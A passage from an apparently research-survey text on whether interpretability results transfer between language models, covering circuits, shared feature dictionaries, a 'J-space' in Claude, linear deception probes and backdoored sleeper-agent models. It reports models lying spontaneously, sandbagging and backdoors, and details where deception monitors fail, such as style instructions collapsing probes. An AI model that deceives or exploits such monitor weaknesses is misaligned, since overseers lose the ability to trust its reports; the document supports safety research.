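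Tigges and colleagues worked out the indirect-object circuit at the end of training to find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. The circuit has three steps: some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and a last group promotes the remaining one. For each step, the team disrupted the heads expected to carry it out and compared the damage with that from disrupting everything that could affect the step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for more than 70% at the last step. These figures stayed stable over training and were also high in models up to 2.8 billion parameters. The models differed slightly; for example, the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect repeated names.

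A description of the three steps would have stayed accurate later in training and in a model more than fifteen times the size, although a list of heads made at one checkpoint would soon have been wrong. This is the study's best evidence for carrying a finding from a small model to a larger one. But it covers only one task, and the team measured steps they already knew to look for. With a score of 60%, the models may also reach the same answer in other ways. The earlier failures of circuits on reworded prompts are another reason to be cautious about what "the algorithm for this task" means.

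Corresponding components in two models can have opposite effects on performance. Copy suppression heads lower the scores of words that appeared earlier in the text and that the model is already likely to predict. In the original indirect-object circuit, from GPT-2 Small, these heads hurt performance because they lower the score of the right name. In Pythia they help, because both names already have high scores by the time the heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that has occurred more often, which is the wrong one.

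Each copy suppression head performs the same function in both models, but the effect on the task is reversed because the heads receive different inputs. Removing these heads from GPT-2 Small would increase its preference for the right name, so someone might recommend the same edit for Pythia, where it would do harm. In this case the second premise holds, but the third, that the structure does the same job in the target, fails.

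Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the number of components in its circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for indirect objects and for verbs, and 0.9 for years. These figures are rough because the models span only a handful of sizes. If the trend continues, a circuit found in a small model will omit some of the components that do the same job in a large one. The omissions would matter little in a description of the algorithm, but anyone who needs to switch a behaviour off completely would have to find the missing components.

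Pythia is small by current standards. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a much larger model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It examined how the model produces the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice question once it has computed which option is right. The standard methods, including activation patching, worked at that size and identified a fairly small set of heads and MLPs with the most direct effect on the chosen letter. Some of the heads seemed to represent a position in a list, such as "the second option". But when the team replaced the usual A, B, C and D with random letters, this interpretation explained the heads' behaviour only in part.

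The procedure carried over to a large model, but the explanation carried over only partly, even to different labels in the same model. The study did not try to match Chinchilla's circuit with one in a smaller model. It therefore supports the claim that researchers can examine large models directly, but doesn't show that they could rely on smaller ones instead.

### One feature dictionary for several families

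All the Pythia models share a design and a training recipe. Two projects from 2026 use one common set of features for several model families from different developers.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single sparse autoencoder on four models of about 1 billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. These models split text into tokens differently, so the team first found the points at which all four had processed exactly the same text. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, which translate its activations into a shared dictionary and back. Each dictionary entry is meant to stand for the same thing in all four models.

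The common dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the activations as separate dictionaries did. When the team ran each model on its own and took the 128 most active entries for a piece of text, an average of 59 were the same in all four models. The strength of a typical entry also had a correlation of 0.785 across models, 1.8 times as high as when the team trained separate dictionaries and matched their entries afterwards.

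They then froze the dictionary and attached models it had not been trained on, fitting only a new encoder and decoder for each. When they left out each of the four original models in turn and attached it later, it reached on average 98% of the quality of its own dedicated autoencoder. A chat-tuned Llama and a model from Tencent, a developer not represented in the original four, did as well with the frozen dictionary as with their own dedicated autoencoders. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, in which three-quarters of the layers use a different kind of attention, reached 97%.

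Some of this agreement comes from the training itself. The objective trains the dictionary to reconstruct one model's activations from another's entries, and a newly attached model learns to activate the same entries as the original models. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training optimises two of their three measures of sharing. They also report that three runs with different seeds gave closely matching reconstruction results, but Paulo and Belrose show that two autoencoders can reconstruct equally well with different features.

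Although training did not optimise what the entries mean, descriptions that clearly identified an entry in one model usually fitted it in the others too, with an average clarity score of 0.85 out of 1. However, only 17% of the entries tested had a description that clear in any model. Clear descriptions were similarly scarce in dictionaries for single models. The team also searched for features tied to 13 kinds of concept that earlier researchers had reported, and six features passed the tests in all four models.

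Agreement was weaker on what the features do. Scores for how well an entry captures a pattern in the input had an average correlation of 0.52 between models, and scores for its effect on the output had an average correlation of 0.48. But steering with the same entry shifted every model towards the same concept. Ognev and colleagues call this partial alignment and conclude that the models still differ partly in the computation they perform with a shared feature. These results, like those on the copy suppression heads, support the second premise better than the third.

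Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a common space into which each model's activations are mapped by a simple linear adapter. They trained the space on Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, froze it, and then fitted an adapter for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They also trained an autoencoder in this space, with 32 of its 32,768 features active at a time. When two models were given the same text, their active features had an overlap score of 0.59 to 0.61, compared with about 0.001 by chance. A score of about 0.6 means that the two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. Scores were just as high for pairs that included OLMo, although the autoencoder had not been trained on OLMo's activations.

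Probes also transferred to OLMo. The team used the four original models together to train one probe for each of nine properties, which included refusal, sycophancy and toxicity but not deception. The average AUROC was 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on OLMo, even though the training used no labelled examples from OLMo. Some of the tests were easy. For toxicity, the positive examples came from a collection of online comments and the negative ones from news articles, so a probe could score perfectly by telling comments from news. For bias, where both sets of examples came from the same question collection, the probe's AUROC fell from at least 0.956 on the original models to 0.853 on OLMo.

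An average can also hide a failure on one property, so a safety team that checks only the overall figure would miss it. Kim and colleagues took a tool that describes Qwen2.5's activations in ordinary language and used the common space to apply it to other models. Using the descriptions of OLMo's activations, a classifier identified which of the nine properties was involved 85% of the time overall, but only 6% of the time for sentiment. The probe could easily read sentiment from OLMo in the common space, so the tool's descriptions lost information that was present in the activations.

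The paper's most important evidence on universality is a screening result in its appendix. Before building the common space, the team screened nine candidate models by fitting a linear map between each one's activations and Llama's, then testing whether the map could pick out the matching text from 4,096 possibilities. Four models scored between 98.6% and 99.6%. The other five, which included versions of Gemma, Mistral and Phi, scored between 0.1% and 4.7%, and the team left them out. The overlap figures therefore describe only models that had already passed a test of similarity. The team added ten more checkpoints to the space without trouble, but all of them came from the four model families it had used to train the space.

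A failed screen does not prove that a model has different features. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 failed, but a smaller Gemma 3 was one of the four models in SharedSAE, which trains a separate encoder for each model instead of relying on one linear map to Llama. No model fell between a clear pass and a clear fail, which may point to a technical obstacle in some families rather than a difference in what they represent. In either case, a tool that depends on linear adapters would fail on more than half of the models tried. The screen can at least flag such models beforehand, and it needs only activations from both models, not labelled data.

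Kim and colleagues also fed one model's translated activation into the later layers of another. When Llama supplied the earlier layers and Qwen the later ones, the combined model completed a sentence about its identity with "I am Qwen". Its predictions generally followed those of the model that supplied the later layers. (The team replaced the activation at only one position, so the receiving model still had its own representations of the preceding text.) Two models can therefore have closely matching representations of a prompt halfway through their layers and then process them differently.

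### A workspace found in Claude

Most of the findings so far were first made in small models, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reports a prominent finding that started in a large commercial model. It studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The idea of a global workspace comes from neuroscience, where it refers to a small store of information that many brain processes can use at once and that a person can report.

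To look for something similar, they measured how a small change in the activations at a given layer affects which words the model is likely to produce, now or later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. This gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Reading an activation along these directions produces a short list of words the model is disposed to use, even if it never does. They call the method the Jacobian lens and the part of the activations it picks out the J-space.

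The J-space matters for reasoning as well as for speech. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in it while Claude was reading a Spanish text, Claude named the wrong language when asked and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it kept writing in Spanish. When the J-space was suppressed, the model remained fluent but struggled with complex reasoning. The J-space is appealing for safety work because words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared in it during some tests even when the model's output did not contain them.

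An outside researcher has reproduced the central finding in a model from another developer. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, contributed to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. By core claims, he means that the model stores intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives access to it. He does not take a position on whether this resembles a workspace in the brain. Smaller demonstrations include *J-Space*, a Hugging Face blog post that reproduces a small example on an open model.

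Nanda had expected such a memory to exist. A model that reasons in several steps before producing a word has to keep the intermediate results somewhere, and the residual stream is the only channel between layers. If many circuits use the concept "basketball", it is efficient for all of them to read it from the same direction. Like Trott's argument about induction heads, this argument explains why a mechanism should recur by identifying a requirement that all such models share. It is a reason to expect a working memory in an unexamined transformer, but not to expect any particular content in it.

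The replication found weaker evidence that models answer some questions in separate steps. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris", or it might combine a vague notion of Frenchness with that of a capital. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers changed the answer much more than swapping the answer itself did, which is evidence for separate steps. In Qwen, Nanda found that the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts. He doubts some of the paper's detailed claims about the properties of the space, and suspects that some may not generalise between models.

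A regularity and a procedure carried over from Claude to Qwen, but researchers have to compute the lens anew for each model. This takes little compute, since Nanda found that ten short prompts can be enough. Qwen has the space too, but signs of bad intent might not show up there as they did in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues found that the contents of the space depend on training. After the training that turns a base model into an assistant, the space began to include the assistant's own reactions, such as concern about safety, while the model was still reading the user's message. A different training recipe might produce a space with the same structure but different contents. Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses in an audit, but he does not expect it to flag everything important.

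### Outside the tested range

The comparisons between models cover a narrow range of sizes. Trott's largest network had 410 million parameters, and the largest in which Tigges and colleagues looked for circuits had 2.8 billion. The largest model that anyone attached to a common dictionary or interface had about 15 billion, and Nanda's replication used 27 billion. Larger models may resemble each other more. In Trott's study, pairs of larger networks had more similar histories, which fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow and learn from more data. If this convergence continued up to the most capable systems, extrapolation would get easier with time. But a trend that ends at 410 million parameters is weak evidence that it will, and Ognev and colleagues note that researchers dispute how far the convergence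 goes.

The tasks are also narrow. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models could learn, and they warn that harder tasks allow more varied algorithms. Networks can solve even an easy task like modular addition with more than one algorithm. Misleading developers over a long project is much more complicated than picking a name or a verb. No small model can do it, so there is no small-model circuit to extrapolate from.

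Nearly all the models are transformers trained to predict text, much of it from the web. The developers of Llama, Qwen and OLMo made many of the same choices, so agreement among these models is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experiments. The main exception is the Qwen3.5 model with mixed attention, but it was used to test whether features carry over, not whether circuits do.

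Trott points out a more basic problem, which is that researchers can study only the models that companies and laboratories had reasons to build and release, and these are not representative of the models that could exist. Few developers publish several seeds or intermediate checkpoints, so his kind of study is impossible for most models. If a developer has trained its leading model only once, nobody can tell which of its mechanisms another training run with the same setup would reproduce. A structural finding from that model could be typical of everything the developer builds next, or it could change with the seed, the way the layer in which a 14-million-parameter Pythia forms its previous-token head does.

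## Deception detectors in new settings and larger models

Suppose a successor model does represent deception along a direction that a probe can find. The third premise is that this structure does the same job in the successor, in the conditions of use, as it did in the source model. Researchers have tested this for deception more than for any other hazard. Their results range from perfect detection to probes that rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one:

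- Does a probe trained on one set of lies work on other topics and other kinds of deception?
- Does the same training procedure produce a good probe in a larger model?
- Can lies that a model tells on instruction stand in for lies that it chooses to tell?

There is good evidence that the procedure works in larger models. The evidence on new kinds of deception is mixed, and there is little evidence on lies that a model chooses to tell.

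### Training a probe and reading its score

To train a deception probe, a researcher collects honest and deceptive answers, runs the model on each and records the activations at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the answer. The probe converts a weighted sum of these activations into a probability:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

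Here the *x*'s are the numbers in the activation, the *w*'s are the weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and *b* until the probability is close to 1 for deceptive examples and close to 0 for honest ones. A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 means 95%.

That 95% assumes that half of all answers are lies, because training sets usually contain equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers. Under that assumption, a score of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 that an answer is a lie. If a deployed model lies in one answer in 1,000, the same score means odds of about 20 to 999, or a 2% chance, even if the probe works as well as it did in training. AUROC does not depend on how common lies are because it only compares lies with honest answers. But a monitor needs an alarm threshold, and AUROC does not show how many false alarms a threshold will cause.

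A probe can also fit its training data without tracking deception. Each activation in the largest Gemma 3 model has 5,376 numbers, and Kumar trained his probes on about 1,200 examples at a time. With more weights than examples, many different sets of weights can separate the training examples perfectly, and some may track something else.

The best-known claim that such probes generalise comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Luikham (2026) recounts in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* that the team trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, such as one about insider trading. Kumar cites an AUROC of 0.999 from this work, on Llama-3.3-70B.

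### A stress test on Gemma 3

Kumar's own study, from May 2026, tested how far such scores can be trusted. He used the chat-tuned Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples:

- Quiz questions, which the model answered once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to give a false answer. For the green pigment that plants use to trap sunlight, the largest model answered "chlorophyll" when it had to be honest and "phyllocyanin" when it had to lie.
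- Role-play, in which the model plays a character who deceives.
- Belief contradictions, from a benchmark called MASK, in which the model's stated answer conflicts with what it appears to believe.

He also planned a dataset on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, but the models almost never complied, and none produced more than one usable example.

On quiz questions, the best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored between 0.48 and 0.56, so the probes were using something that word counts miss. That could be the model's intention to deceive or the instruction itself, because attention can carry information from the prompt to the last token of the answer. To reduce this second risk, Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one.

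He then had the models answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's, a small child's or a robot's, and applied the same probes.

| Parameters | Plain answers | Mean over eight styles | Worst and best style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.000 | 0.652 | 0.499 to 0.820 |
| 4 billion | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.542 to 0.865 |
| 12 billion | 1.000 | 0.609 | 0.566 to 0.672 |
| 27 billion | 0.993 | 0.485 | 0.429 to 0.544 |

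In the largest model, an instruction to talk like a pirate made a nearly perfect detector no better than chance. Kumar attributes this to the probes relying on differences in style between honest and false answers in the plain data, perhaps in length or hedging. A style instruction overrides these differences, and larger models follow it more faithfully.

To test this, he added examples in four of the styles to the training data, retrained the probes for the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models, and tested them on the other four styles. The mean AUROC was 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger. He concludes that the collapse was entirely due to narrow training data.

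For the largest model, his figures support a weaker conclusion. The probe that collapsed read layer 27, but the retrained one read layer 34. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 on the four test styles, against 0.485 at layer 27. Training on varied data added another 0.062, so most of the recovery came with the change of layer. Kumar acknowledges that the layers differ but doesn't discuss how much of the improvement this may explain.

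On plain answers, probes at every layer beyond the first 30% of the network had an AUROC above 0.996. A team that chose its layer by that score could have ended up with either the fragile probe or the sturdier one, and would have needed to test them on styled answers to tell them apart.

### The lie or the instruction to lie

Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the quiz answers that were meant to be false still contained the correct answer. Kumar scored these failed lies separately. The AUROC was 1.000 for successful lies and 0.998 for failed ones in the 27-billion-parameter model, and 0.998 and 0.999, respectively, in the 4-billion-parameter model.

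The probes seem to detect that the model has been told to deceive. If they detected false statements, failed lies should have scored more like honest answers. Kumar's check for a successful lie was crude because it only searched the answer for the expected words. It counted one answer about World War II as a lie because the expected answer was "WWII". Some answers are therefore in the wrong group, but probably too few to explain why failed and successful lies scored so similarly.

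Kumar points out that such a probe could still be useful, since an intention to deceive is worth flagging even if the attempt fails. But his data cannot show whether the probes detect the intention to deceive or just the prompt, because every deceptive example came with a prompt that called for deception. The difference matters most for a model that deceives on its own initiative, because there is then no instruction for a probe to detect.

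The study is also limited because it is one author's work on one model family. Kumar says the pattern across model sizes needs to be replicated in other families before anyone draws general conclusions from it.

### Other topics and other kinds of deception

Kumar also tested each probe on the two kinds of deception it had not been trained on. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the kind it was trained on, but the results were much worse on the others.

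| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Quiz → belief contradictions | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → quiz | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → belief contradictions | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Belief contradictions → quiz | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Belief contradictions → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

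On belief contradictions, the role-play probe has an AUROC of 0.854 in the 4-billion-parameter model, so it scores the deceptive answer higher than the honest one in about 85 of 100 random pairs. In the 27-billion-parameter model, its AUROC is 0.222, so it scores the honest answer higher in about 78 of 100 pairs, and an alarm built on it would tend to flag honest answers instead of lies.

Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC from 0.222 to 0.778, so the activations do contain relevant information. But a team would need labelled belief contradictions from the larger model to know to reverse it, and with those it could train a new probe, which scored 1.00. A test on role-play would not have revealed the problem, since the probe's AUROC there was 0.982 in the smaller model and 1.00 in the larger. Checking the transfer at 4 billion parameters would also have been misleading, because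 it failed badly at 27 billion.

One possible cause is that the two kinds of deception show up best at different layers. Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that suited the test data, found no improvement on average and concluded that the larger models represent the kinds of deception separately. However, he reports an average of 0.602 for the original probes in the largest model, while the six figures in the table average 0.418, and he does not explain the difference. Another possible cause is a surface trait that goes with lies in one dataset and with honesty in another, which would produce scores well below 0.5.

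Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction, partly because the direction in which the activations vary most gives an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This argument is weak because an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it worked almost perfectly within each dataset. The failures of transfer are better evidence, though specifically against a single direction that works for every kind of deception.

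*Rift* (June 2026) reports much better transfer. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, probes trained on lies about one topic (geography, science or history) perfectly separated lies from honest answers on the other two. The main objection, which the paper itself raises, is that every lie came from the same role-play template, an invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe could therefore have got a perfect score by recognising the template.

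The study therefore added lies from a bluffing game and tested whether probes trained on one template and model family worked on the other template and a different family, using three families in all. To make activations comparable across families, it described each one by its similarity to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts, which gives 48 numbers for a model of any size. The average AUROC was 0.933 when only the family changed and 0.821 when the template changed too, which suggests that the probes relied partly on the template.

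Prompt length also complicates the results, because the prompts for lies were longer. When the study padded the honest prompts to match, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 held at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3, so the study leaves that case unresolved. All the models in these tests had fewer than 4 billion parameters.

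The headline figures of *Rift* and the Gemma study make them seem to conflict more than they do. A probe can keep working when the topic of a lie changes, as from geography to history, but fail when the way the model deceives and the way researchers elicited the deception change, as from role-play to belief contradictions. A report that a probe works on unseen data is therefore informative only if it specifies what was new about the data.

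A probe may fail to transfer because it lacks the necessary information or because it uses the wrong part of the available information. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found evidence for the second explanation. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play and tested them on three other datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The AUROC was 0.706 and 0.874 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging.

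They then broke the role-play activations down into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the top 100. Probes trained on the test datasets using only these components scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, so the components contained enough information. They trained on role-play again using only 8 to 15 components, chosen for their performance on the test dataset. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

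This is an upper bound, because choosing the components required labelled examples from the test dataset. A probe restricted to the components that the role-play probe relied on most transferred about as badly as the ordinary one. Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no labels from the new setting. They had a language model describe each component from the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on it, and rate how well the contrast between them was likely to generalise. Probes restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging, which closes 78% and 25% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the upper bound.

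A developer could use this method on a successor model before anyone had labelled examples of its lies. But the results come from one model and one training dataset, and the improvement was smallest on sandbagging, where the ordinary probe did worst.

### The same procedure in larger models

None of this shows that larger models are harder to probe. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each of five Llama models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion. Their main dataset pairs a truthful and a deceptive reply to the same question, in conversations where an assistant knows a sensitive fact. The probes' AUROC was above 0.98 for every model and tended to rise with model size. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, the probes flagged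 fewer than 3% of truthful replies in models above 1 billion parameters.

The Gemma results on plain answers agree with this. Together, these results are good evidence that the procedure carries over to larger models if the developer has labelled examples like those the probe will be used on.

False alarms rose when the examples differed from the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on MASK and applied them to their own conversations. On the Qwen models, a threshold that caught 90% of lies now flagged more than 30% of truthful replies, instead of less than 3%. The Llama probes transferred better, especially in larger models, but they too raised more false alarms than probes trained on the right data.

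The source of the replies also mattered. People or other AI models had written the replies in the main dataset. When the team trained a probe on those and applied it to replies that the 8-billion-parameter Llama had written itself, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful ones at the strictest thresholds. A developer who refits a probe for a successor model therefore can't assume that an existing collection of lies will work, even if the successor reads the same text.

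It is unclear whether robustness improves with size. In Gemma, transfer got worse between 4 and 27 billion parameters in four of the six pairings, while the Llama results suggest that it improves with size. The two studies used different data and different measures, so we can't tell whether the model families explain the difference.

### Lies on instruction and lies by choice

Safety teams care most about lies that nobody asked for, but these are hard to collect, so most research relies on instructed lies. In *Rift*'s bluffing game, the model makes up its own falsehood, but its prompt still includes the instruction that it must make the other player believe something false to win.

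Hollinsworth and colleagues had both instructed and spontaneous lies to test, because their models sometimes deceived without being told to. They compared each lie with a truthful reply in the same scenario. The probability that a probe scored the lie higher was between 0.90 and 1.00 for instructed lies and between 0.53 and 0.72 for spontaneous ones. At the team's usual threshold, the probes caught 9% of the spontaneous lies in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 2% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

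The overall scores gave no hint of this. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the AUROC over all lies was 0.98, but only 122 of the 2,928 lies were spontaneous. A probe that ranked every instructed lie correctly and guessed on the rest would score

(2,806 × 1 + 122 × 0.5) / 2,928 ≈ 0.98

The team does not take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. Many misled by omission, euphemism or emphasis. In one case, a religious leader asked how safe his donation shipments were. The reply labelled deceptive and the truthful reply both disclosed, in almost the same words, that disguised explosives had passed through undetected. The probe scored both at 0.09, which may be correct if the first reply was mislabelled.

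Luikham found much better transfer in a similar model, Llama-3.1-70B. He had one AI model write scenarios that gave Llama a reason to deceive but no instruction to, and another judge which of Llama's answers were deceptive. A probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on these spontaneous answers. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.981 on other spontaneous answers and nearly matched the first probe on instructed ones, with 0.999 compared to 1.000.

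The 0.918 may be slightly too high, because it comes from the combination of token positions that worked best. Performance also depends on which distinction the team wants the probe to make. When Luikham trained a probe to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, the version trained on instructed answers correctly classified 99.5% of spontaneous honest answers but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

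The gap between 0.918 and 0.53 to 0.72 probably has more than one cause. Luikham's scenarios were meant to produce deception and may have produced more blatant cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared replies within a scenario, so a probe could not raise its score by recognising which scenarios tend to produce lies, while Luikham's AUROC has no such control. Both studies used AI judges to identify the lies, and Luikham's judge agreed with a human on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings.

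The results suggest that probes trained on instructed lies can catch clear spontaneous lies but may miss almost all subtle ones. Subtle lies are also the ones human readers are most likely to overlook, and so where they most need a probe's help. Luikham's results favour training on spontaneous lies if a developer can obtain even a modest number of them.

He also has causal evidence that the two kinds of deception share some mechanisms. Pushing the activations against the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 35% for random directions. The number of fabrications was small, but the difference is large. The directions for the two kinds of deception also had a cosine similarity of 0.44 to 0.52, compared with 0.01 by chance. In *Rift*, however, subtracting the deception direction in a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned none of eight lies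 into the truth, and adding it to honest runs produced incoherent text.

Part of the explanation may be where the direction is taken from. Luikham's steering worked best with directions from the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. A probe could barely detect spontaneous deception at that point (AUROC 0.604) and worked better elsewhere.

### Probes on deployed models

Some developers already run probes on live traffic, but the published accounts cover misuse by users rather than deception by the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind probes that Google now uses in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model already computes. The team's preferred probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as having a language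 model check each prompt, with comparable accuracy.

The main obstacle was again a change in conditions. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, which can happen when a probe averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score +5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average is (100 − 20) / 40 = +2, and the probe flags the prompt. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is (100 − 980) / 1,000 = −0.88, and the probe misses the same request. One of the team's solutions uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average.

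Good performance across conditions required both a better probe design and varied training data, as in the Gemma 3 stress test. When the probe passed the 8% of prompts it was most uncertain about to a language model, the two together made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence still often succeed.

Running a model with a different batch size or numerical precision alters its activations slightly. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found that these changes did not matter for probes that read the prompt.

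Misuse is easier to label than deception, because a person can usually tell from a prompt whether it asks for help with an attack, while identifying a lie also requires knowing what the model believes. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that developers usually have a language model write the training examples, because real labelled conversations are scarcest for the concepts they most want to monitor. In the study's tests on Gemma-3-27B, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 lowered AUROC by a few hundredths for some probes and by up to 0.21 for others. Because probes differ this much in how many examples they need, a developer with a reliable misuse probe can't infer how much data a deception probe would need.

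Public reports describe monitoring for deception during development. *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from the model's later training and looked for sparse autoencoder features linked to deception and other concepts. Another Anthropic system card covers monitoring features during deception by omission and has a section on "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". If a model represents role-play and deception alike, a monitor may raise false alarms over fiction, and a probe trained on role-play may have learned to detect fiction instead of deception.

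## From models made to misbehave to models that do so by themselves

Researchers who want to study a misbehaving model usually have to train or prompt one to behave badly, because natural cases are rare. They call such a model a model organism. Relying on model organisms adds a second way for the third premise to fail, because a deception probe may work on models that researchers trained to deceive but fail on a model that came to deceive during ordinary training.

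The main argument for using model organisms is that researchers know what behaviour they trained into them. A team that has trained a model to favour Italian food knows what an interpretability tool should find, can count how often the tool finds it, and can compare the model with the version from before that training. Researchers can't make these checks on a model that misbehaves for unknown reasons. The main objection is that the training may create the structure that the tool finds, or make an existing one much easier to see. In that case, the tool may not work as well on a model that acquired the behaviour in some other way.

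### A switch that almost any probe can find

The sleeper-agent probes, which Anthropic published in 2024, are an early example. Anthropic tested them on models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The team needed only two short texts to build a detector, and neither mentioned code or dates. In both, an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gives a direction. A coding prompt's position along this direction predicted whether the model would insert a flaw, with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written a word.

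This surprised the team, but the follow-up tests make the method look less impressive as a way to find deception. Detectors built from questions that merely had an obvious true answer reached an AUROC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, whether a coding prompt would trigger the bad behaviour was one of the largest differences between prompts, so many directions picked it up. The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the sleeper-agent training.

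Anthropic warned that the feature may be so prominent only because of how the team inserted the backdoor. This is plausible because one detail of the prompt, the trigger, determines which of two opposite behaviours the model is trained to produce, so a model that represents the trigger strongly will do well in training. A model that learned to deceive in ordinary training might have no such trigger. The probes did work across several base models, triggers and ways of inserting the backdoor, but every backdoored model tested had a trigger of this kind.

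### Three narrow fine-tunes, one direction

Emergent misalignment is a better test of the objection, because the broad misbehaviour does not appear in the training data. For example, a model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. If fine-tuning builds an entirely new structure that causes this misbehaviour, we might expect different training topics to produce different structures.

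*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares three model organisms that other researchers had made from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Each fine-tune shifts the model's activations, and the paper's sharing index measures how closely the three shifts point the same way. The shifts scored 0.90 on average and between 0.84 and 0.94 in every layer measured, whereas unrelated directions would score about 0.014.

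The fairer comparison is with 0.11, the score for random adapters. (An adapter is the small set of extra weights that stores a fine-tune.) Before computing the index, Nadaf removes a component that the shifts have in common, which leaves some correlation even between models that share nothing. The random adapters' score measures this correlation. The real organisms scored 0.90 with or without the removal.

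The comparison with random adapters rules out chance, but those adapters have not learned anything. Three models fine-tuned on good advice might also move in a common direction, for instance towards a certain way of giving advice, and the index has no control for this. A control is needed because Nadaf also found that fine-tuning on harmless data from four domains raised the log-probability of a set of misaligned answers by 115 units, nearly as much as the 128 units from harmful data. Yet the model trained on harmless data gave misaligned answers only 1% of the time, compared with 27% for the model trained on harmful data. Much of what fine-tuning does to a model is therefore not specific to misalignment.

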